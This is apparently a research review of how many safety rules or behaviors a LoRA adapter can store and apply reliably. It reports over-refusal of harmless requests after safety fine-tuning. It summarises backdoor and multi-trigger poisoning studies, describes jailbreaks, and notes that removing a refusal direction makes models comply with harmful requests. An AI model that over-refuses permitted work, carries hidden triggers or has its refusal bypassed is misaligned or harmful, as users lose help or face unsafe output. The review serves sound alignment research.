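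In the random-token test, total storage grew faster than rank. Between rank 1 and rank 16, it grew about as $r^{1.13}$, so an adapter with 16 times the rank stored about 23 times as many bits.

Adapters reach these totals only after very long training. The totals measured after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34% lower than those after 256,000 steps, and each doubling of the training time was still adding 2 to 7% at the end. Over the full run, the rank-16 adapter was trained on each of its 4,096 sequences about 32,000 times. A developer who trains a safety patch for a few passes over the data will use only part of the adapter's capacity.

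The base model's knowledge does not help an adapter store random tokens. When Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a model with random weights, and let training adjust the overall scale of the model's output, most stored 2 to 7% more per parameter than they did on the pretrained model. That knowledge does help with rules, which can build on concepts the model already has. The bits-per-parameter figures measure how much an adapter can store, but not how many bits a rule takes up.

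### What training puts into the adapter

Most fine-tuning stores far less than the adapter's maximum, and the amount depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the right answer and the model learns to reproduce it token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Tan and colleagues compared the two on the same rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The task was to read a field, such as an ID number, from a personnel record in the prompt. They also planted training questions about secret codes that were not in the prompt, so the model could answer them only from what the adapter had stored. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. Repetition made a large difference for the eight-digit codes. After three passes through the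 training set, the adapter had stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a code that appeared once in the set, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times.

Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets. The model never wrote any of the eight-digit codes, so it never received a reward for one. Even for two-digit codes that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the 1,536 sampled answers were right.

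How well reinforcement learning teaches a behavioral constraint would depend on the response required. It can strengthen a refusal that the model already gives some of the time. It is unlikely to teach the model to refer quarry operators to a particular office and phone number, because the model would have to guess the number before it could be rewarded, whereas supervised examples can supply the number.

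On three-digit addition, which the base model could mostly do already, both methods brought accuracy to about 94%. By then the supervised adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the other adapter had stored about 57. Both amounts are tiny for an adapter with 2.2 million parameters, but the measure excludes any general skill the adapter gained.

Thinking Machines argued on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning needs little adapter capacity. A single reward at the end of an attempt provides roughly one bit, at least with the policy-gradient methods in common use. Training on 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has nearly ten times as many parameters. In their experiments, rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

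Supervised training needs more. Thinking Machines trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on two large collections of examples, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. High-rank adapters improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank ones kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner it happened. They did not hit a wall, but each further step taught them less. The study concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under two conditions: the adapter covers all layers, especially the MLP matrices, and it has more parameters than there is information to learn. (Very large batches of examples can also put LoRA at a disadvantage, and raising the rank does not help with that.)

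### A reasoning gain in 26 bytes

Some changes in behavior need almost no storage. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a variant called TinyLoRA whose size does not depend on the width of the model. It changes a weight matrix $W$ by

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^T$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions of $W$ itself and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, and many layers can share the same ones.

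Training 13 adapter parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With 120 parameters, the model reached 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

Instructions for solving math problems would not fit in 208 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that only its style had to change, for instance toward longer answers. Results for Llama models support the idea that performance depends mostly on the base model. They generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen's original training may also have included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than small ones. All the tests were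 on math.

A general tendency, such as refusing more readily, might take about as few parameters to install. But the 13 parameters pushed the model in one direction on every problem, so the update did not have to distinguish problems that called for the change from those that did not. A rule that applies only in some cases requires that distinction, and fifty such rules require fifty distinctions, unless the base model already draws them.

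### Phone numbers and edited facts

Researchers have also trained adapters on items they can count. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One training set was a phone book of invented people, and an answer was scored as correct only if the number matched exactly. The other contained statements that contradict facts the model had already learned, such as one that places Paris in Italy. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

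At every rank, accuracy held up to a certain load and then dropped sharply. Low ranks reached this saturation first, and high ranks carried larger loads. The gains became smaller as the rank rose. To compare ranks, Back and colleagues divided the largest load that an adapter could hold at a set accuracy, $T_{max}$, by its number of trained parameters:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{T_{max}}{N_{params}}$$

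Efficiency peaked at low ranks, around rank 4, and declined from there.

That seems to contradict the random-token results, in which higher ranks stored more per parameter. The likely explanation is that these adapters were far from full. A phone-book entry takes up about 25 tokens, so the largest phone book had some 800 entries. Each entry's ten random digits contain 33 bits, which makes about 27,000 bits in total. Even a rank-2 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 6 million parameters, which could hold 12 million bits at 2 bits each, so it was failing at under 1% of its capacity.

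Training time is a more plausible limit. Every adapter trained for 1,500 steps on 8 examples at a time, regardless of phone book size. Each entry appeared about 300 times in training when the phone book had 40 entries, but only about 15 times when it had 800, so load and repetition changed together. Rank still made a difference at equal repetition, perhaps because a higher-rank adapter changes more with each training step. The size of the largest test, 20,000 tokens, also limits how efficient a large adapter can appear. A rank-1024 adapter has 256 times as many parameters as a rank-4 one, so to be equally efficient it would have to hold 256 times as many tokens, far more than the test contained.

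When training a set of rules, saturation can appear long before the adapter is full, and more training may shift the point where this happens. If a developer adds rules without adding training steps, each rule gets less training.

The form of the training data matters too. Back and colleagues taught rank-16 adapters the introductions of 15 recent research papers and scored the model's answers to questions about them from 0 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 after training on 40 questions and answers per paper, and 6.8 with a mixture of formats. By analogy, examples of a rule in use should teach it better than the text of the rule. (Splitting a large phone book among eight small adapters also helped, but only as long as the system always chose the right one.)

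### When learning a few facts harms the model

An adapter can store every item it was trained on and still be unusable because it damages the rest of the model. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, they asked the model 21,036 questions, using ten different prompts for each. It answered 2,732 of them correctly every time and 14,373 incorrectly every time. They then trained it on between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts and asked all the questions again.

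The adapter learned 500 new facts perfectly and 98% of 3,000. The damage to other answers was severe and began early.

| New facts in training | Share learned | Always-known answers that became unknown (of 2,732) | Questions the model declined to answer (3,189 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 758 |
| 10 | 100% | 409 | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | 392 | 0 |
| 100 | 98% | 314 | 1 |
| 500, plus 500 known facts | 99% | 802 | 1 |

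The last column matters most for safety. Before training, the model declined about 15% of the questions, typically because it could not find or verify the information. Training on one new fact removed three quarters of those replies, and training on ten removed all of them. The training data contained only confident answers, and the model learned to answer confidently. This shows that an adapter can erase a general behavior that nobody meant to change. The lost replies were admissions of ignorance, not refusals of dangerous requests, so the experiment does not show that safety refusals would disappear as quickly.

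By this count, training on ten facts did more harm than training on a hundred. After training on ten, the model answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times, whereas its most common answer before training had come up 661 times. Batches held up to 16 examples, so ten passes over ten facts changed the weights only about ten times. The likely cause is a high learning rate and very narrow data, rather than the adapter running out of room.

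Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell as the number of new facts rose. Pletenev and colleagues saw a similar decline in a Mistral model, whose scores dropped sharply between one and ten new facts and recovered slightly at a hundred.

An adapter's storage limit is the most items it can hold, given its size, its placement and how long it trains. Its damage limit is the most items it can learn before the model's other behavior becomes unacceptably worse. That limit depends on the training data, the learning rate and how much deterioration a developer will accept, and it can be far lower than the storage limit. The rank-1 adapter above has about 1.8 million parameters, which can store about 3.5 million bits. If picking the right answer to a question takes 20 bits, enough to choose among a million possibilities, then 3,000 facts need 60,000 bits, less than 2% of the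 storage. Yet the damage was already substantial at ten facts. A higher rank would have added storage without fixing the damage.

Extra training data can raise the damage limit, but it has drawbacks. When Pletenev and colleagues trained an adapter on 3,000 new facts, mixing in ten facts the model already knew for each new one cut the share of questions on which the model got worse from 23.5% to 14.9%. But the adapter learned only 48% of the new facts in the same ten training passes. Adding paraphrases of the new facts sped up learning and protected the TruthfulQA score, but using ten paraphrases per fact lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

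Training an adapter can also damage performance on tasks close to the one it was trained on. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) describes a rank-16 adapter trained on correct worked solutions to math problems. The adapter raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.6% to 81.0%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics fell from 55.6% to 1.1%. The multiple-choice test expects a letter within 32 tokens, so the model probably failed because it had learned to write out long solutions, not because it had forgotten its mathematics. A safety rule that changes the format of replies could cause the same kind of failure, and a developer who tests only the rule would miss it.

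### How small an adapter can become

David and colleagues ask how much of a trained adapter its behavior really needs. They compress the adapter, load it back into the base model and measure how much of the improvement is left. If $L_0$ is the base model's loss (its prediction error) on new examples of the task, $L_{raw}$ the loss with the full adapter and $L_r$ the loss with the adapter compressed to $r$ bits per value, the share that survives is

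$$\text{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{raw}}$$

The behavioral rate is the smallest $r$ at which a compressed adapter keeps 90% of the full adapter's reduction in loss. For example, if the full adapter lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.60, the compressed version must reach a loss of 0.64 or lower. This rate is an upper estimate of what the behavior needs, because a better compression method might keep the same gain at a smaller $r$.

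The rate depends on the base model as much as on the data. For the same math examples, it was 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics. With about 40 million values per adapter, that is about 16 million bits on the first model and 41 million on the second. An adapter stores only changes to what its base model already does, and those changes differ between models. The ranking of tasks by rate can also differ. Of three tasks, tagging figures in financial reports needed the lowest rate on six of the seven models compared, but the math task needed a lower rate on Qwen2.5-7B.

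Predicting the rate before training is still unsolved. A statistic based on how each example would change the weights ranked datasets well on Mistral-7B, with a correlation of 0.92, and moderately well on Qwen2.5-7B. On new models, its correlation with the rate was close to zero or negative. So a developer who has measured how small a safety patch can be on one model has to measure again on the next.

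In one test, David and colleagues came close to varying the number of independent rules directly. The adapter had to learn which of 16 labels belonged to each of 128 combinations of two properties. By changing how they generated the labels, they varied the total independent information in the table from 4 bits to 512. The behavioral rate did not simply rise with that amount. So a developer who knows exactly how much independent information a set of rules contains still can't tell from that alone how small the adapter can be.

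Once an adapter exists, its rate is easier to estimate. Let $\alpha_{90}$ be the lowest strength at which the full update still keeps 90% of its gain, and let $\gamma$ be the fraction of its strength that survives when each value shrinks to one bit. The rate is then close to

$$R^* \approx \frac{\alpha_{90}}{\gamma}$$

An update that works at 40% strength, with $\gamma = 0.8$, needs about 0.5 bits per value. Across 42 adapters for five models, this estimate was typically off by 0.07 bits. The estimate suggests that an update compresses well if it is stronger than it needs to be, but that rules that only just outweigh the model's usual answer would not survive much compression.

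Compression also shows why changes in the weights are a poor guide to changes in behavior. David and colleagues compressed a math adapter for Mistral-7B to about one bit per value in two ways. One method treated all values alike. The other allocated bits to minimize error in the reconstructed weights. Its error was lower (0.54 against 0.56), but it kept only 3% of the adapter's gain on GSM8K, against 86% for the simpler method. It had dropped whole rows of small values to save space, and some of these were essential. When required to keep all rows, it also preserved 86% of the gain.

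A safety patch that looks almost unchanged after compression may therefore have stopped working. Compression can also reduce the harm an adapter does. An adapter trained on deliberately mismatched explanations cut Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 77.6% to 23.7%, and compressing it raised the score to 82.9%, above the base model. Much of the harm was in the strongest directions of the update, which compression weakened. Keeping 90% of the gain on average is too loose a standard for a set of rules, because an adapter with fifty equally important rules could meet it and still lose five of them completely.

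### A budget for rules

Dividing the capacity by the size of a rule gives a first estimate of how many rules fit. Assume that each constraint takes 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain English text. A rank-16 adapter on a 7B model would then hold

$$\frac{80{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = 8{,}000$$

independent constraints. The figure of 10,000 bits is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has measured how many bits a behavioral constraint needs. The result changes in proportion: 80,000 rules at 1,000 bits each, or 80 rules at a million.

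Existing measurements do little to narrow the range. TinyLoRA improved a model's math with 208 bits, while the compressed math adapter for Qwen2.5-7B needed 16 million, a fifth of the budget. The number of rules that fit can also be estimated from the training data, using Thinking Machines' figure of about one bit of information per token of typical text. If a developer writes 1,000 replies of 200 tokens for each rule, memorizing them word for word takes up to 200,000 bits, and the adapter has room for 400 rules. Learning the rule behind the replies should take far fewer bits, but training does not guarantee that the adapter stores only the rule.

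Even if the estimate of 10,000 bits per rule is right, 8,000 is an upper bound on the number of independent rules the adapter can hold at 2 bits per parameter. At 3.4 bits the bound would be 13,600, and rules that share concepts could take up less room. The bound assumes that training fills the adapter completely, which took tens of thousands of repetitions with random tokens. It also assumes that the rules don't interfere with each other and that the model can tell which one applies. The random-token test measures only recall of stored sequences, so it leaves out most of what makes a rule reliable, including whether the model follows it in unseen cases and holds back where it doesn't apply. The calculation also ignores damage to the base model, which began at a small fraction of the capacity in the experiments with facts.

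An adapter that stores 8,000 rules won't necessarily follow all of them at once. If each rule held 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all 8,000 would hold in only 0.03% of test rounds.

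## How many behaviors have been trained into one adapter

Published experiments have trained only a handful of clearly different behaviors into one adapter and tested them together, although an ordinary adapter could in theory store thousands of rules. Most safety adapters are trained for one broad behavior, refusing many kinds of harmful request. The most direct test of separate conditional behaviors used four. All four worked together on two models, but one became much less reliable on a third.

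### Refusal as one broad behavior

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Teaching such a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at mathematics and science, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that LoRA largely avoids this loss. They fine-tuned three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe, and their accuracy stayed close to the original on competition mathematics (AIME), science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems. To measure safety, a separate model, Llama Guard, classified the models' answers to two sets of harmful questions, one of which spans 14 categories of harm.

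Rank 1 was enough on the 14-billion-parameter model, where it gave the best compromise between safety and mathematics of the ranks tested, and nearly the best between safety and science. Where the update was applied mattered more than its rank. Each MLP block has three matrices, and adapting only the up projection worked at least as well as adapting all three, while adapting only the down projection was clearly worse. Adapting 16 middle layers worked almost as well as adapting all 48. A rank-1 update to the up projections in those 16 layers has about 300,000 trained parameters. Full fine-tuning changed most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, far more than refusal seems to need.

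Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a linear model of fine-tuning. Its central quantity is the intrinsic dimension of a task, the sum of the squared strengths of its directions divided by the square of the largest strength. The value is close to 1 if one direction dominates, and it is 10 for ten equally strong directions. Let $C$ be the error of a model that has learned nothing about the new task, and $D_{new}$ the task's intrinsic dimension. An update of rank $r$ then leaves an error of at least

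$$C\left(1 - \frac{r}{D_{new}}\right)$$

whenever $r$ is below $D_{new}$. Refusal, with a dimension near 1, fits into rank 1. A rule set with fifty equally strong and unrelated responses has a dimension of 50, so in this model a rank-16 update would leave at least 68% of the error.

Surplus rank also harms the model's old abilities. If the rank exceeds what the new task needs by $\Delta$, the error on those abilities can rise to about $C\,\Delta/D_{old}$, where $D_{old}$ is their intrinsic dimension. This happens because the new training examples contain faint traces of the old inputs, and training uses the spare directions to cancel the model's response to them. Complex abilities such as reasoning presumably have a high intrinsic dimension, so they can tolerate a few spare directions.

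To test the theory, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to refuse. LoRA no longer gave a good compromise, which they attributed to instruction following being a simpler ability than reasoning. That explanation is doubtful because Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, got good results from LoRA on three larger chat models. The small model's size may have been the problem.

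Mou and colleagues trained against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They used 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies. For full fine-tuning, they also tried adding 12,000 general examples to protect the model's other abilities. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the WildJailbreak test and the score on MMLU.

| Model and measure | Before training | Full, safety data only | Full, safety and general data | LoRA, safety data only |
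|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | 18.3% | 0.05% | 15.3% | 0.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | 40.1% | 0.05% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Mistral-7B, attacks | 56.7% | 0% | 29.4% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 | 53.4 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped almost every attack, but the Llama and Mistral models lost most of their MMLU score, and many of the aligned models' replies were refusals of harmless requests. Adding general data repaired the damage but let many attacks succeed again. The adapters mostly avoided both problems without any general data. Rank made little difference, though very high ranks slightly weakened the safety gain and very low ranks reduced general ability slightly more.

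In a further experiment, Mou and colleagues split 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added one group per training round. On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8% and finally 1.5%, with little loss of general ability. This is the closest refusal training comes to a count of rules, but it counts only conditions, because all 15 types call for a safe reply to a harmful request. The scores also cover whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether the attack types from the first round still failed after the third.

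Neither study tested harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused to explain how to clean a rifle would score no worse on jailbreak tests, mathematics or MMLU. The results show that a low-rank adapter can easily train a model to refuse, but they give little evidence of how precisely the model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### From one refusal direction to many rules

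Xue and Mirzasoleiman chose low ranks because Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in chat models, a result summarized in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026). The direction lies in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Removing the direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse.

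Later work found more structure. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues identified several independent refusal directions, as well as whole cones of them, in which mixtures of the basic directions also control refusal. They also showed that two perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because changing one can alter the effect of the other. (A model's later layers can mix what an earlier layer kept apart.)

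That finding weakens an argument by Mou and colleagues, who attribute the harmlessness of their adapters to geometry. They compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original weights. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular. But low values can arise by chance. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the highest among the thousands of pairs in such a comparison would be around 0.06. The contrast with adapters for finance and programming is more informative, because those overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage to general performance.

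*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of requests too vague to answer. Each kind has its own direction, and related kinds have similar ones. Yet steering a model along any of the eleven has much the same effect: it makes the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly changes how the model words the refusal. This is likely because all the kinds share a core of internal features, and each also has a smaller set of its own.

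So a low rank for refusal implies a low rank only for safety rules that call for refusal. Other rules call for a referral to a licensing authority, a partial answer or a question about the user's age, and the refusal experiments don't show that these responses can share refusal's direction.

Refusal training also relies heavily on what the base model can already do. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe answers to 80% of harmful prompts before they trained it. An adapter for such a model mainly has to strengthen the link between requests the model already recognizes and a reply it already gives. For a rule about a company's refund policy, the model would start with neither the recognition nor the reply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* also cites work from 2025 in which models represent harmfulness and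 refusal separately, at different positions in the text.

Developers can create finer control through training. Another group fine-tuned with a different refusal marker for each category and obtained separate directions for controlling refusals in each. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that, in Gemma-2-9B, removing internal features aligned with one category's direction mainly reduced refusals in that category. Separate controls for related rules are therefore possible, but developers can't count on refusal training to produce them.

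### Four conditional behaviors in one model

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, trained behaviors that depend on an explicit condition. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Attackers use backdoors to hide misbehavior, but Li and colleagues used them for control, with triggers that the operator places in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message). They chose four behaviors:

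- Safety: with the trigger, the model refuses harmful requests.
- Style: it opens its reply with a fixed friendly sentence.
- Identity: it states a fixed profile name.
- Access: it answers medical questions after a line that says access is granted. Without the trigger, it gives a disclaimer and a referral.

They first trained each behavior alone with LoRA, on 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and behavior, the trigger worked every time. The two exceptions were on Gemma-2-9B, where the trigger worked 94% of the time for the style behavior and 82% for the access behavior. Without the trigger, the behavior appeared in at most 4% of tests. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ten to twenty triggered examples were enough for the trigger to work almost every time.

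A low rate without the trigger is less reassuring for the safety behavior. When the trigger was absent, three of the four models gave no triggered-style refusals to harmful prompts, and in one of the paper's examples, the untriggered model goes along with a request for an app to evade speed cameras. That result is perfect for a switch but would be dangerous for a safety patch, because the model might be safe only while the operator's trigger is in place.

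Li and colleagues then put all four behaviors into one model. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each kept a nearly perfect activation rate. On Gemma-2-9B, safety, identity and style still worked, but the rate for access, already the weakest behavior on that model, dropped substantially. If failures were independent, the four rates measured separately on Gemma would give a joint reliability of 77%, even without interference. Li and colleagues describe strong behaviors suppressing weak ones, but their discussion gives no figures for how often one trigger sets off another's behavior. They also don't state the rank of their adapters, so we can't calculate the number of behaviors per unit of rank.

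These conditions are much easier to recognize than those of a real safety rule, because each trigger is an exact string in a fixed place, while a request for help with a weapon can be worded in many different ways. Most of the responses are also nearly fixed strings. The experiment shows that one model can keep four triggered behaviors separate, which is necessary for following four rules but far from sufficient.

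Research on attacks has also put several triggers into one model. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) compares models with one trigger to models with three and finds only small differences in how well each trigger works. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses models with eight triggered behaviors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals, to study how removing one affects the others. Both papers study triggers in a model, and neither gives a limit for adapters of a given rank.

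### Safety policies that operators can switch off

Compliance2LoRA uses constraints that are closer to real rules. Pathmanathan and Huang trained a hypernetwork, a second network that takes a list of safety policies and produces a matching LoRA adapter. The policies cover kinds of harm such as violence, misinformation and privacy violations. An operator can leave a policy out and get a different adapter without having to train one for each possible combination, of which there would be 1,024 with ten policies. The generated adapter is small for its job because every layer of the model uses the same matrices.

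With all policies switched on, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 97.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 93.6% when the policies were written into the prompt. So a single adapter can cover several policies at once. But the overall safety rate doesn't show that each policy had its own effect, since a general tendency to refuse could produce the same figure.

Pathmanathan and Huang switched off two of three policies at a time and counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned each one. With the misinformation and privacy policies off, mentions of them fell by 77% and 52%, and mentions of the sexual-content policy barely changed. With the privacy and sexual-content policies off, mentions of them fell by 54% and 31%, but mentions of misinformation, which should have stayed the same, rose by 34%. Some of the alternative methods had the same problem. When the policies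 were in the smaller model's prompt, mentions of the untouched policy changed by 64%. Some of the shift may therefore come from how models reason about related policies rather than from the adapter's limited capacity.

Mentioning a policy is also different from obeying it. In some categories, including violence, the model stayed safe after the relevant policy was switched off, because its original training already covered those categories.

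Developers can also combine behaviors without training an adapter, by adding steering vectors to the model's internal state while it runs. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), every method of applying two vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) offers an explanation. Researchers fit each vector to the internal states of an unsteered model. The first vector shifts those states, so the second acts on states unlike those it was fitted to and may no longer point toward its trait. Training all behaviors together in one adapter avoids this mismatch, because each is learned with the others present. Steering vectors also act on every input, so they resemble rules about tone more than rules that apply only under certain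 conditions.

### The missing experiment

Existing studies vary either the number of behaviors or the rank, and no known experiment varies both. For example, *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) reports scores of 93.2, 93.5 and 93.5 at ranks 8, 16 and 32 for the single skill of setting up automated software checks. Increasing the training data from 64 to 128 examples lowered the score to 88.2, so the choice of data affected the score far more than the rank did. Even rank 8 may have been much more than one skill needed.

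The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 rules at ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64, once with a shared response and once with a different response for each rule, giving every rule the same number of training passes. Li and colleagues needed about 150 seconds on one processor to train one behavior into Llama-3.1-8B. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rules, all 32 adapters would take about 28 hours.

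If the algebra of a single layer also held for a full adapter, only the sets with separate responses would begin to fail as the number of behaviors exceeded the rank. A real adapter spans many layers, so the failures may begin at a much larger number of behaviors or not appear in this range at all. Either result would be more useful than further evidence that a rank-1 update can teach refusal.

### Many rules in one prompt

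Rules in a prompt are a useful comparison because the model doesn't have to store them. They stay in its context while it writes, so if it still breaks them, lack of storage can't be the reason.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compares such failures with lapses of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The study combined up to five formatting rules, such as using no commas or adding a postscript. Some tests also included arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of replies that followed every rule.

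| Rules | o4-mini | o4-mini, three problems | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1, three problems | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B, three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 85% | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 97% | 62% | 100% | 70% | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 55% | 33% | 65% | 65% | 95% | 75% |

Each figure rests on about 20 replies, so differences of five or ten points mean little, but the drop at five rules is still clear for two of the models. The models obeyed bans on commas or certain words in at least 99% of replies, even when the bans were combined with other rules, but they broke rules that required a certain number of items much more often. In separate tests with one rule and one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a set phrase fell by 50 points. Unlike a ban, which applies at every word, a closing phrase requires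 the model to retain the instruction until the end of the reply.

Vasileva's larger test shows that each rule becomes less reliable as others join it. Across 15 models, the average success rate for a single rule among $k$ rules was close to

$$72\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

which gives about 41% for eight rules. All eight held in only 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test and since superseded, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Planning the answer first made no consistent difference, and having the model check and revise its answer raised the limit by one rule at most.

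Models can follow many more rules when the rules are simpler. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 words to include in one text. The strongest models' performance stayed stable up to a threshold and then declined quickly. By contrast, *Instruction Capacity* describes a test that used long instructions from practical use, many of them conditional. Even the best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of the instructions.

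An adapter with ample storage could still run into these limits, because the model has to apply its rules while writing the answer. The comparison is imperfect, since training can turn a rule into a habit that needs no attention. It also fits better for rules about format, tone and disclaimers, which all apply to the same reply, than for conditional rules.

### Rules that contradict each other

Some sets of rules are impossible to satisfy together, such as avoiding the letter "e" and including the word "telephone". Vasileva built 444 prompts around contradictions like this, and no model passed any of them. When a required word contained a banned letter, the models consistently favored the word, including it in 73% of cases and avoiding the letter in none. A developer who trains contradictory rules into an adapter may likewise get a model that favors one rule over another without the developer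 having chosen which.

Larger sets of rules are more likely to contain a contradiction. Vasileva's software discarded impossible combinations before testing the models, rejecting about 32% of randomly drawn sets of four rules and about 98% of sets of twelve. Both figures are roughly consistent with 6% of pairs conflicting, because four rules form 6 pairs and twelve form 66. Without this filter, nearly all the failures at twelve rules would have looked like a limit of the models.

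Three constraints can conflict even when any two of them are compatible, so checking pairs isn't always enough. For example, five sentences of at most ten words each can't add up to a hundred words. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) includes a check that covers the number of sentences, their length and the total number of words together.

Other pairs are hard but possible to satisfy together. Mittal tested four pairs that seemed likely to clash, and the results suggest that intuition is a poor guide to which rules will interfere. Combining a word limit with a set number of bullet points lowered joint success by 15 to 22 points on all three models, compared with ordinary pairs. But combining a postscript with quotation marks around the whole reply, which Mittal had classed as incompatible, did better than ordinary pairs, by margins ranging from slight to large.

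Conditional rules contradict each other only where their conditions overlap. The eight triggered behaviors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* include writing everything in capitals and writing everything in lowercase. One model can learn both because each has its own trigger, but no reply can do both when the two triggers appear together. Safety rules overlap in less obvious ways. A medical assistant may be trained to answer doctors' questions about doses and also never to discuss lethal doses with anyone. Both rules apply when a doctor asks about a lethal dose. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, so if each pair independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict is 71%.

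If two rules require different outputs for the same input, a higher rank can't satisfy both. The developer has to decide which rule takes priority or narrow the conditions under which one of them applies. When the problem is a lack of capacity, each rule works on its own, a reply that satisfies all the applicable rules exists, and failures become rarer with a higher rank and equally thorough training.

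Access may have failed on Gemma because the triggers competed within the reply, or because training the other behaviors damaged it. Three of the four behaviors in Backdoor4Good affect how the reply begins or insert a fixed string, so they may compete for the same place when several triggers are active. Llama and Qwen carried the same four behaviors, so a general lack of capacity is unlikely. Testing the combined Gemma model with only the access trigger present would help to separate the two explanations. Access should work again if the triggers were competing, and still fail if training damaged it.

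## Whether a constraint applies where it should

A rule can apply too narrowly or too broadly. Under-reach means it misses cases it should cover, perhaps because the user rewords the request, writes in another language, spreads the request over a long conversation or only hints at it. Spillover means it changes answers to harmless inputs. For example, a refusal rule with both errors would answer a request for pipe bomb instructions written in Finnish but refuse a question about how to store household chemicals safely. Backdoor4Good used exact-string triggers, which left little room for either error.

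### How one update can make both errors

At each layer, a rank-$r$ update's output depends on the input only through the $r$ numbers that the matrix $A$ computes from it. If an incidental feature always accompanies the intended condition in the training examples, those numbers may track that feature instead of the condition, or a mixture of the two.

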